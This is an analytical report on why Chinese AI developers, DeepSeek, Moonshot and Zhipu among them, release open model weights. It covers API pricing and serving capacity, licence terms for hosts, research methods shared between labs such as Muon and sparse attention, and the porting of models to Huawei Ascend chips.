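| Output | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |
| New input | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Input already stored from an earlier request | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The peak price for output is about $4, slightly more than the launch price. For the smaller V4-Flash, it rose from $0.28 to $1.32 (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

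Hosts could recover their money much sooner at these prices. The host whose costs are six times DeepSeek's previously needed 60 months. If it matched the new prices, it would need about 13 months selling only output at peak hours, or 40 months selling only new input at off-peak hours. 虎嗅网 also doubts that Liang's claim about hosts fully holds after the price change.

DeepSeek published the weights of the new V4-Pro under the MIT licence on the day it announced the price increase. Doing both makes sense for a developer that wants to shed traffic, because users who would accept a higher price may still leave if another host offers the same model for less. But DeepSeek might have done the same if it only wanted more income and had always intended to publish. Figures for how much traffic moved to other hosts after the new prices took effect on 17 August would help to decide between these explanations,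 but neither DeepSeek nor the hosts appear to have released any.

The gap between peak and off-peak prices is better evidence of a shortage than the price increase, because a company that only wanted more revenue would have less reason to charge half as much at night. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its resources more sensibly, and encouraged customers to move their work to other times. Its peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, which is evening and night in the United States. American hosts therefore help DeepSeek least when it is busiest, unless they also attract customers who work during the Chinese day. DeepSeek depends mainly on hosts and private installations in China and its neighbours to reduce its peak load, and advanced chips are harder to get there than in America.

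However, DeepSeek did not restrict its free chatbot, and even gave the chatbot's users access to the new V4-Pro. Free users take up chips that could serve paying customers, so a company turning away many paying customers would normally cut free use first.

### What 16,000 Ascend chips can carry

Cunningham's estimates give rough values for DeepSeek. Its capacity, K, is 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day if all its Ascends run V4-Pro and 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly run V4-Flash. Demand, D, is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, counting only paid use. In the worst case for DeepSeek, capacity is 3.1 trillion and demand is 10 trillion, so 69% of the demand could go elsewhere without DeepSeek losing money. If the Ascends mostly run V4-Flash, even the lowest estimate of capacity exceeds the highest estimate of demand, so DeepSeek loses money when any customer leaves.

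The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Cunningham estimates that V4-Flash handles about 70% of DeepSeek's agentic traffic (requests from software that calls the model repeatedly to complete a task). DeepSeek also has its Nvidia chips, though it would rather use them for research.

But these numbers can't show that DeepSeek serves everyone who wants to pay. Cunningham's demand figure comes from DeepSeek's revenue and prices, so it counts only the tokens DeepSeek sold and leaves out demand from customers who gave up after hitting a limit.

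Daily totals also hide peak demand. Suppose DeepSeek's customers use 8 trillion tokens a day, half of them in the seven peak hours. Four trillion tokens in seven hours is a rate of nearly 14 trillion a day, which a fleet mostly running V4-Flash might or might not sustain. DeepSeek may not have had all the Ascends when it raised its prices, because Liang had told investors to expect the new Huawei systems in the third or fourth quarter. According to 张, in *DeepSeek宣布API涨价，8月17日起峰值价格最高涨至27元，新版V4 Pro正式上线*, the limits DeepSeek publishes with its prices allow 500 simultaneous API requests to V4-Pro and 2,500 to V4-Flash, so capacity is presumably tightest for the large model.

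OpenRouter's traffic gives a rough idea of how much DeepSeek usage outside hosts might handle. Cunningham estimates that OpenRouter routes about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models, and some of those tokens may go to hosts other than DeepSeek. If all of them did, the hosts would be handling between a ninth and a little over a third as much as DeepSeek's own paid service. This excludes what the hosts sell directly to customers.

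DeepSeek probably had some unserved demand in 2026, mostly for V4-Pro during the Chinese working day. This seems unlikely to be a major reason the company publishes its weights, because it did so before the shortage, after cutting its prices by three quarters, and again after raising them.

### Kimi K3 and its hosts

Moonshot is a better case for the unserved-demand argument, since it admitted that it had run out of capacity for Kimi K3. But it promised to publish the weights when it launched K3 and only later stopped accepting new subscriptions, so the queue can't have caused the decision. Moonshot could still have anticipated the queue after its experience with K2.5 in March, and according to Interconnected, it almost certainly needs other providers to meet demand.

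Few users can run K3 themselves. The compressed files that Moonshot published on 27 July take up 1.56 terabytes. Loading them requires the memory of at least twelve H200s, and users' conversations require more. *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites analysts who expect few customers to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of its size. Releasing the weights of a model this large shifts the work of serving users mainly to cloud companies.

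On the day of K3's release, Willison (2026) counted seven providers of the model on OpenRouter. Three days later, Microsoft's Azure customers could use it through a host called Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). By late August more than ten providers offered it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. The article distinguishes resellers, which pass requests to someone else's servers, from true hosts, which do the computation so that Moonshot doesn't have to. Many of K3's providers are true hosts. For example, Together AI runs it on its own infrastructure in the United States, and DigitalOcean chose the hardware and tuned the software itself.

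How much of K3's traffic these companies carry is unknown. Moonshot may not know either, because auditing token use is one of the unresolved issues in its talks with the large American clouds. The number of hosts shows that other companies found K3 worth running, but it is weak evidence about how many users Moonshot would otherwise have turned away.

K3 also departs from the usual story because Moonshot wants to be paid for it. The K3 licence, which is stricter than K2's, requires a company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. The threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3, so Amazon would exceed it even if it earned nothing from the model. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt.

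Other Chinese developers have chosen different terms for their large models, as 虎嗅网 and 华尔街见闻 set out:

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement or approval |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nobody |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users whose product earns more than $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts with group revenue above $20 million |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Hosts and makers of coding or office assistants with group revenue above $50 million |
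| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Hosts with group revenue above $10 billion, which must pass a security review |

Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of what the clouds earn from K3. If hosts in the fixed-price model pay the developer a fraction r of their sales, the developer loses nothing as long as s is at most (1 − K/D)/(1 − r). With r = 0.3 and D = 10, the share that can leave without loss to the developer rises from 60% to 86% when K = 4, and from 20% to 29% when K = 8. The fee makes a release safer for any developer, but it helps those with fewer chips more. In practice r would be lower, because 30% is the most Moonshot has asked for and small hosts owe nothing.

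The contracts may also weaken the price competition that makes releasing weights costly for a developer that cannot serve all its users. Most hosts charge the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, even though their costs must differ. 华尔街见闻 finds this suspicious but notes there is no evidence that Moonshot sets the price. The hosts may simply see no reason to charge less while chips are scarce and the model is new. At $15, K3's output cost 17 times as much as V4-Pro's did in July, so K3's hosts had less reason to complain about margins.

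So far the fees have produced little confirmed income. DigitalOcean's chief executive told Reuters that the company has a paid arrangement with Moonshot, which includes help with deployment and early access to the next model. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal but not the split. The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were still at an early stage in late August.

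### Why not license closed weights instead?

If Moonshot needs other companies' chips and wants a share of their revenue, it could keep K3 closed and license it to a few foreign clouds, much as American developers sell closed models through Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms. This would earn more than releasing the weights for free. In the earlier example, where D = 10, K = 4 and the price is 1, a free release leaves the developer with at most 4. If licensed clouds serve the other 6 and pay the developer 30% of their revenue, it takes in 5.8, and it can also raise the price because no unlicensed host can undercut it. A chip shortage is therefore a reason to use outside hosts, but not to let everyone download the weights.

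One possible reason to release weights rather than negotiate with clouds is that clouds have little interest in an unknown company's closed model, as Moonshot's first model would have been. The developer has nothing to bargain with until hosts and customers can test its model, and a public release lets them do so before anyone signs anything. This may explain Moonshot's early choices better than its current ones, now that Microsoft and Google are negotiating with it. But even a famous model gives its developer bargaining power only briefly, because a cloud that dislikes Moonshot's terms can wait a few months for a rival's open model of similar quality. This makes a fast release to many hosts more attractive than a slow negotiation with three clouds.

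Licensing also carries political risk. A developer that depended entirely on licensed American clouds could lose all of them at once if the US government intervened. The Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it considers them a national security threat, though it has rarely used this power. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks it unclear whether the courts would let the government ban American companies from using weights they download, according to Interconnected's summary of his argument. The download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract to share revenue would be much easier to block. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

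Instead of releasing a model or offering it through other clouds, a developer can keep it on its own cloud. Alibaba has experimented with this for its most advanced Qwen model, which keeps both the customers and the revenue in the company. Moonshot has no cloud business of that size. It could rent more chips abroad, but it would have to pay for them before it knew how many customers would come, a risk the host takes when another company runs K3.

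Moonshot's terms for K3 fall somewhere between a free release and a closed licence. Anyone may download the model, and small hosts and internal users owe nothing, but large hosts need a contract. Some customers get Kimi models on terms that hardly look open. Databricks, a data and AI platform, describes the Kimi models it offers as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot" in its terms of use and forbids customers to use the models' output to train a competing model.

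By the autumn Moonshot had a network of hosts and a procedure for charging them, so it could have tried keeping its next flagship closed and supplying it only to partners. Instead, it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot may still need every host it can get, but it could have reached the large ones by contract alone. It therefore probably also values what only a public release provides, such as free internal use, small hosts and the reputation that rescued it after its closed first model.

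## Sharing research when experiments are limited by compute

The research argument for openness is that it saves chips for experiments and training, which are probably what DeepSeek lacks most in late 2026. When one developer runs an experiment and publishes the result, others can skip it and use their chips for something else. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, describes openness in its article *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) as a pragmatic way for Chinese developers to progress faster.

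Suppose five developers all want answers to the same five questions, and each answer takes 100 units of computing. A developer working alone uses 500 units. If each developer instead studies one question and publishes the answer, it uses 100 units on that question and 20 to check that each of the other four answers holds for its own model, for a total of 180. However, a developer that keeps its answer secret and reads everyone else's also uses 180, so it gains from publishing only if it gets something in return.

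### What Moonshot and Zhipu took from DeepSeek

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two designs that other Chinese developers later adopted. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the data a model stores about text it has already processed, so serving users takes less memory. DeepSeekMoE is a version of mixture-of-experts, in which a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek had already tested both designs at scale in its previous model, V2.

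Seven months later, Moonshot acknowledged in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its new model followed a similar design, and published a comparison:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot used some of its own computing power to test the features it changed. In small-scale tests, models with its higher ratio of total to active experts reached the same accuracy as models with DeepSeek's ratio, using about 13% less training computation. Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that draw information from earlier text. Keeping the original number would have reduced the model's error by only about 1%, but would have raised the computation needed to run the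 model by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot gave no estimate of what it saved by starting from DeepSeek's design.

Zhipu adopted a later DeepSeek method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in GLM-5. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. DSA adds a small component, the indexer, which uses little compute to pick out the earlier tokens that matter. Zhipu reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that DSA cut attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Zhipu also learned from DeepSeek that it could add DSA to a nearly finished model instead of training one from scratch.

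DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens for this conversion, and Zhipu found that 20 billion were enough. The difference is about 3% of the 28.5 trillion tokens used to train GLM-5. Zhipu discovered for itself that the shorter conversion worked, so that saving should not be credited to DeepSeek's openness.

Zhipu also did a lot of testing. It tried DSA on a smaller model with 150 billion tokens, and trained four alternative designs on a 9-billion-parameter model with 190 billion tokens each. The four alternatives alone took about eight times as much computation as converting GLM-5, by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Some of DeepSeek's choices did not suit Zhipu. DeepSeek had chosen its number of attention heads to fit Nvidia's H800, so Zhipu used a third fewer for other hardware.

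These checks produced useful negative results, which companies often keep private. One alternative, which limits every second layer to nearby text, lost 30 points on a test of long documents. Developers who read the report can avoid paying to repeat the experiment.

### How Muon passed between three companies

The best-documented exchange concerns Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of training text. For years almost everyone used AdamW, which sets the size of the adjustment separately for each weight. Muon instead treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the adjustment across the matrix's directions. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Moonshot then made it work for larger language models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot tested it by training Moonlight, a model with about 3 billion active parameters,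 on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the model with checkpoints saved during training.

At a larger scale, Moonshot found that some values inside the attention layers grew so large that they could destabilize training. It added a correction and then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. When Zhipu combined Muon with DeepSeek's MLA, the model did worse than one with an older attention design, scoring 33.5 instead of 38.5 on a coding test. Applying Muon to each attention head separately raised the score to 36.7.

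DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites both Jordan's work and Moonshot's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a move to a per-head version for that model. DeepSeek did the same for its next model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) notes that GLM-5 and K3 had also confirmed the advantage. So DeepSeek published an attention design, Zhipu found a problem when combining it with an optimiser that Moonshot had developed, and DeepSeek then used the same kind of fix. DeepSeek also ran its own comparison, so its rivals' results reduced its uncertainty but did not fully replace its own experiment.

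Estimates of how much computation Muon saves vary widely. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites Moonshot's finding that Muon is about twice as efficient as Adam, the method from which AdamW derives. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation for the same result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that it saves only 10% to 15% of training tokens. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon did better in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on language models when the researchers measured training time, because the Muon step took over half of it. That result probably matters less for large developers, because the step runs only once per batch and their batches are very large.

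These figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute Moonshot's work saved DeepSeek. Training Moonlight took about 10²³ operations by the six-operations rule, and the main run of V4-Pro took about 10²⁵. If DeepSeek would otherwise have run its own test like Moonlight, Moonshot's publication saved it compute equal to about 1% of V4-Pro's main run. If DeepSeek would have stayed with AdamW, the saving was between 11% of that run (on the lowest estimate of Muon's advantage) and 100% (on the highest). The saving was probably nearer 1%, because Jordan had already published Muon, and DeepSeek is so interested in efficiency that it would surely have tried it.

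Liang has made two remarks that seem to conflict about how much compute new ideas need. BestHub's *60 Thoughts of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng*, a collection that predates his May meeting with investors, quotes him as saying that copying existing work takes little training, while original research takes many experiments and more compute. But at the meeting he said that exploratory research needs very few chips, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. The remarks can both be true if trying an idea on a small model takes far less compute than proving it on a large one. In that case, the most valuable thing a developer can publish is evidence that a method still works at full size.

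### Papers, code and weights

Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek could have borrowed all of these methods without downloading one another's weights. They trained K2, GLM-5 and V4 from scratch, using designs the others had described in papers. If DeepSeek had published the V3 report but kept the model closed, Moonshot could still have copied its number of layers and attention design.

A company can publish research without releasing its best models. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, yet Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists it with DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team as a source of the most popular papers on the site. DeepSeek's V4 builds on one of ByteDance's ideas, Hyper-Connections, which widens the channel that carries information from layer to layer. DeepSeek found that this made training unstable in deep models and added a mathematical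 constraint to fix it. ByteDance has far more chips than DeepSeek, so a chip shortage can't be the only reason companies publish papers.

Published code saves engineers' time, and it reduces the number of chips a company needs if it runs faster than what the company would have written itself. ByteDance has released verl, a library for training models with reinforcement learning, and Moonshot has released Mooncake, its system for serving models. According to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), such releases have made it easier for others to run models reliably at scale. A developer can publish such code without releasing its model weights.

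Published weights save computation in a different way, by letting others skip the main training run. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 turning V3 into the reasoning model R1, and any company that downloads V3 can start from the same point. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. Developers can also train small models on the outputs of large published ones, which is called distillation, though a paid API can supply those outputs too if its terms allow it.

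Weights also let outsiders check a paper's claims. Meinhardt and colleagues note that US government testers found that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than their developers had reported. Outsiders can check a test score through an API, but they need the weights to measure how much memory a new attention design uses on their own chips. Open weights may make other developers quicker to trust a published method, but Zhipu still tested DSA on its own models even though it had DeepSeek's weights.

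### What comes back from derivatives and shared software

Developers who download a model often fine-tune it, training it a little further for a particular purpose, and publish the result. By mid-2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 113,000 such derivatives of Qwen, compared with 27,000 of Llama and 6,000 of DeepSeek's models. The same US government testers, whose report Meinhardt and colleagues partly reproduce, say these modifications often benefit the original developer.

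Derivatives look like a weak source of research for a company that is short of chips, though. The Qwen model with the most derivatives has only half a billion parameters. It costs very little to fine-tune, but the lessons may not carry over to a model two thousand times larger. DeepSeek and Moonshot specialise in very large models that few outsiders can afford to retrain, so they probably get the fewest free experiments even though they have the most to gain from them. The MIT licence also doesn't require anyone to report what they tried, so a bank that improves DeepSeek's model on its own servers can keep the improvement to itself.

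Faster software is a more plausible return. Every host that runs K3 has a reason to find bugs and speed up the code, and if it publishes its changes, Moonshot can use them on its own chips. But the clearest contribution so far came from Moonshot. K3's attention design did not work with the usual method of reusing stored text between requests, so Moonshot wrote a solution that helped hosts run K3 and gave it to vLLM, a free program for serving models.

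DeepSeek might gain something similar from Moonshot. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, describes a test in which K3 rewrote the low-level code for DeepSeek's sparse attention and cut its running time by 55.1%. DeepSeek could use the rewritten code, if Moonshot shares it, or run K3 on the problem. It could also adopt K3's method for spreading work evenly among a model's experts, which improves on one that DeepSeek published with V3.

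Developers who publish methods that others use thus seem to get something back, mostly rivals' papers. Nothing in these cases suggests that publishing weights brings them much more. There is also no evidence that other developers would stop sharing if one did. They might if DeepSeek stopped, because its work is so widely copied, but a smaller company could probably stop publishing without changing anyone else's behaviour.

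### Why so many companies still train similar models

Liang complains that China has too many model developers and, in Momentum Works' translation, calls it somewhat wasteful that every company does the same thing. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that they pool their research. Published methods reduce duplicated experiments, but companies still duplicate each other's training runs. At six operations per active parameter per training token, the main runs took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2, 7 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5 and 10²⁵ for V4-Pro.

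Open weights could have eliminated some of this repetition. Zhipu could have started GLM-5 from Kimi K2 and used its chips to improve that model, much as DeepSeek made R1 from V3. It trained its own model instead, perhaps because it wanted a different size and mix of data, or did not want its flagship to depend on a competitor. Leading developers therefore forgo the largest saving in compute that open weights offer them. Companies that build on another developer's model more often lack the means to train a large one themselves.

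They also keep much of their training data private, and data may now matter more than new methods. Liang told the investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. In the V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek says the later stages of training used no new algorithms and all the substantive changes were in the data. Competitors who read this learn to focus on data, but each must still build its own dataset.

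### Rivals with more chips can read the same papers

American companies can use Chinese methods as freely as Zhipu can. DeepSeek published GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error that uses less compute, and researchers at Meta built on it. Hugging Face quotes Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at OpenAI, as saying that GRPO greatly accelerated such work at most US laboratories. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American developer of open models, cites two of Moonshot's papers.

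Suppose an American company has 20 units of computing power and each of five Chinese developers has 1. Each Chinese developer finds a different method that makes chips 10% more productive. If they all keep their methods secret, the American company's lead over each of them falls from 20 times to about 18 times. If they all publish, everyone's chips become 61% more productive and the lead stays at 20 times. On these numbers, Chinese developers that want to catch up with American ones would do better to keep their methods secret.

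The result reverses if the American company had already found all five methods and told nobody. Its lead over each Chinese developer would then be 29 times if the Chinese developers kept their methods secret and 20 times if they shared them. Since the leading American companies publish few details of their designs, outsiders can't tell which situation is more common. Tworek's remark suggests that GRPO, at least, was new to many of these companies. But Liang thinks American developers take costs less seriously because they have enough money and chips. If so, they may be slow to adopt methods that mainly save money and compute.

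Once a developer publishes its method in a paper, keeping the model's weights closed cannot make the method secret again. A developer that has decided to publish its research therefore has fewer secrets to protect by withholding the weights, although it still has revenue to protect.

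## Open models and the market for Huawei Ascend and other Chinese chips

Customers buy AI chips to run particular models, so Huawei can't sell an Ascend to a bank that wants DeepSeek unless DeepSeek's models run well on it. Nvidia has a long head start in software. Most customers own its chips, so programmers write for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and customers keep buying Nvidia chips because most software already works on them. A Chinese chipmaker can't reproduce all of that software, but it can adapt its chips to the few models that account for most of the demand.

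Adapting a model to a chip costs roughly the same however many customers use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work costs 20 million yuan and the chipmaker earns 20,000 yuan on each chip. It then has to sell 1,000 extra chips to recover the cost. If each hospital buys 16 chips, that takes 63 hospitals. An open-weight model can attract that many chip buyers, because any hospital, bank or cloud company may run it on its own hardware. With a closed model, the only buyers are the developer and perhaps a few licensed clouds.

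Huawei has tried to supply models itself. In 2025 it promised to publish its Pangu models and CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, by the end of the year. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) summarises a conference speech that put winning over outside programmers at the centre of the company's plans. According to Fortune (2025), Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued that a more open-source environment would benefit China. But *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) points out that, despite Pangu, Huawei has no leading laboratory of its own to prove what its chips can do.

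### What it takes to move a model from CUDA to Ascend

A model's code is a long series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. For each operation, the chip needs a kernel, a low-level routine that controls how the chip moves data and does the arithmetic. Nvidia and outside programmers have written fast CUDA kernels for nearly all of these operations. Ascend chips instead use Huawei's CANN software, which handles common operations well but can be slow or fail on unusual ones.

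DeepSeek's V4 has many unusual operations. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how long different operations took during further training of V4-Pro on Huawei's older 910C chips. Multiplying the experts' matrices kept the chips' matrix units busy more than 90% of the time. The kernel for the training step of V4's sparse attention took about 17% of all computation time, more than any other kernel, but the arithmetic units were working for less than a tenth of that time. The chips spent the rest fetching scattered pieces of data.

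A chip also has to support the model's number format. V4 stores its experts' weights in a four-bit format, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the free model-serving program SGLang. At half a byte each, the 284 billion weights of V4-Flash would fill about 142 gigabytes. Huawei's 910 chips don't support this format. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran V4-Flash on sixteen of them, using an 8-bit version that took up about 300 gigabytes and a 16-bit version with image input that took up about 540. The newsletter article *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment* notes that Ascend chips now support 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so the newest generation should avoid most of this extra memory use.

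Large models also need many chips, which must exchange data. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's data goes to the chips that hold its experts, and the results come back. DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups, so that a chip computes with one group while the data for the next is still arriving. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that serving was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this overlap as with good code that lacked it, and that DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

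The report also works out how fast the links between chips need to be. Let h be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d the width of an expert's inner layer. An expert consists of three matrices of h × d weights, and each weight takes two operations, so sending one token to one expert requires 6hd operations. The chips move 3h bytes, because each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back. That gives 6hd/3h = 2d operations per byte. For V4-Pro d is 3,072, so the ratio is 6,144. If C is the number of operations a chip performs per second and B the number of bytes its links carry per second, the computation can hide the exchange completely as long as

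C/B ≤ 6,144.

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second, and faster links bring little benefit. DeepSeek advised chipmakers to aim for this balance instead of continually adding bandwidth. Both Huawei and Nvidia can use this advice.

A method that works in one setting may matter less in another. In the 910C training runs, the chips spent 52% of their time exchanging data, but the exchange between experts was only about 8%. Most of the delay came from other ways of splitting the model across chips. DeepSeek's schedule for training across groups of chips did not suit the 910C either, because it needs more memory and the model already filled 52 to 55 of each chip's 64 gigabytes.

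Compilers can reduce the rewriting. In TileLang, a programming language for kernels, an engineer describes how to cut the data into blocks and the compiler produces code for a particular chip. DeepSeek used it to replace most of V4's hundreds of small operations with fewer, combined kernels. But code that moves easily between chips isn't always fast. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that rewriting by hand one routine from Triton, a language similar to TileLang, cut its running time from 2,307 microseconds to 309.

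A chipmaker could write many of these kernels from a technical report alone and test their speed on random numbers, but it needs the real weights to check that the whole model still gives the right answers. One of the faults Yu fixed corrupted the model's output without a crash or warning. Under DeepSeek's MIT licence, a chipmaker can download the weights, find such faults and pass the adapted model on to customers without asking DeepSeek. Firms outside China can do the same. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a port to an older generation of chips from the American company AMD.

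### From R1 to V4

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. By mid-February, Huawei, Hygon, Moore Threads, Enflame and other Chinese chipmakers had announced that their products could run DeepSeek's models. Most had no known partnership with DeepSeek, but they could start from the published files.

DeepSeek and Chinese chipmakers cooperated more closely on V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that DeepSeek released in September 2025. Huawei and Cambricon supported it on the day of release, and according to Hugging Face they did so with working code that anyone could run, not just an online demonstration. To be ready that day, the chipmakers presumably had the model, or a detailed description of it, beforehand. This kind of support requires the developer's help as well as publication of the model.

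According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for serving.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) counted eight Chinese chipmakers that supported it on the first day. Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads could run both V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which is less than a fifth the size. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head could run only V4-Flash. Previously, chipmakers other than Nvidia had typically added support months after a model's release.

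Release-day support still left customers with a lot of work. Yu had to make twelve changes to the Ascend version of vLLM, the free serving program, before the two V4-Flash systems worked. Yu also had to keep several speed-increasing features off because they produced errors, and the chips sometimes failed under sustained load and needed a restart. Many of the faults appeared only when Yu added images or split the model in a way that the standard text version doesn't use, so a bank that only wants a chatbot might avoid most of them. Yu's image version matched or beat the reference scores on two tests, which showed that the adapted model was working correctly.

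Some accounts of the launch exaggerated DeepSeek's move to Huawei. Capacity described V4 as optimised for Ascend rather than Nvidia. DeepSeek had tested its expert-exchange method on both companies' chips, but the version it first published was for Nvidia's CUDA. LMSYS listed three kinds of Nvidia hardware, AMD's chips and Ascend-type processors among the platforms that could run V4 at launch.

The launch coincided with a rush to order the Ascend 950. Reuters reported on 29 April that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and companies that rent out computing power were trying to place orders. Shares in SMIC, which makes the chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong. But according to The Information, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s weeks before the release, and the price of the 950PR version had already risen by 20%.

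People with direct knowledge of these orders told The Information that the companies wanted to sell V4 through their clouds and build it into their own products. That is good evidence that a model can increase demand for chips among companies other than its developer. DeepSeek's own allotment was 16,000 Ascend 950s, less than a tenth of what the three companies ordered. The companies would have wanted the 950PR even without V4, because Chinese companies had trouble importing Nvidia's chips and the 950PR was considerably better than the H20.

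### The July paper and the software that followed

In July 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a group including Huawei had completed "full-parameter post-training" of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training adjusts a finished model for particular tasks, and "full-parameter" means the group updated every weight instead of adding a small extra component. Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement gave no figures for speed or efficiency.

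*SLAI T-Rex* reports performance figures. Its title includes the initials of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, one of Huawei's partners in the announcement, so it probably describes the same project. The main measure is model FLOPs utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that goes into useful work on the model. V4-Pro reached 11.67% with the existing open-source method for Ascend. The team raised this to 34.22%, 2.93 times the starting figure, by splitting the model across the chips differently, moving some data to ordinary computer memory while the chips were working, and rewriting the slowest kernels.

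At that rate the same job takes about a third of the time, or a third of the chips. The starting point was low, so a team that had already tuned its code would gain less. Both methods ran on Ascend, so the comparison doesn't measure how far the 910C is behind Nvidia.

The training raised V4-Pro's average score on operations research problems, such as scheduling and allocating resources, from 70.2% to 77.3%. A run with V4-Flash on 128 chips completed all 800 steps without a numerical failure. These results do not show that the 910C could handle V4-Pro's main training run, which covered more than 32 trillion tokens. But the project shows how published weights help Huawei. They let a research institute take the best available Chinese model, find out why it ran slowly on Huawei's chips and fix much of the problem. The team also plans to publish its improved kernels.

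Then, on 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six tools, including TileLang, its own matrix library DeepGEMM, and DeepEP, which handles the exchange of data between a model's experts. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) explains that programmers can now use the same Python commands for Nvidia and Ascend hardware, which saves rewriting and debugging.

DeepSeek also reportedly plans to use far more Huawei chips. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) describes an order for 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, worth an estimated $2.56 billion, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the company wants to train its next main model mostly on the Ascend 950. Neither plan appears to have official confirmation.

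### Why DeepSeek does work that benefits Huawei

DeepSeek's engineers could have spent this time on their own models, but the company also runs its service on Ascends, so faster software saves it money. If its 16,000 chips cost 80,000 yuan each, roughly the price of a 950PR in October, the total is 1.28 billion yuan. Software that makes them 10% faster spares DeepSeek from buying another 128 million yuan of chips, which is probably more than the engineers cost. For the reported order of 160,000 chips, the same improvement would be worth about $256 million. DeepSeek would have good reason to do most of this work even if it had no interest in helping Huawei, and publishing the code afterwards costs little.

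According to ChinaTalk, Liang also told investors that the main purpose of buying Huawei's chips was to support a domestic hardware ecosystem. The remark, from the unconfirmed transcript, is plausible because telling investors that their money is going partly to help an industry is not an obvious way to impress them. But it was also a safe thing for the head of a prominent Chinese company to say. Either way, the remark is about buying chips and doesn't mention publishing weights.

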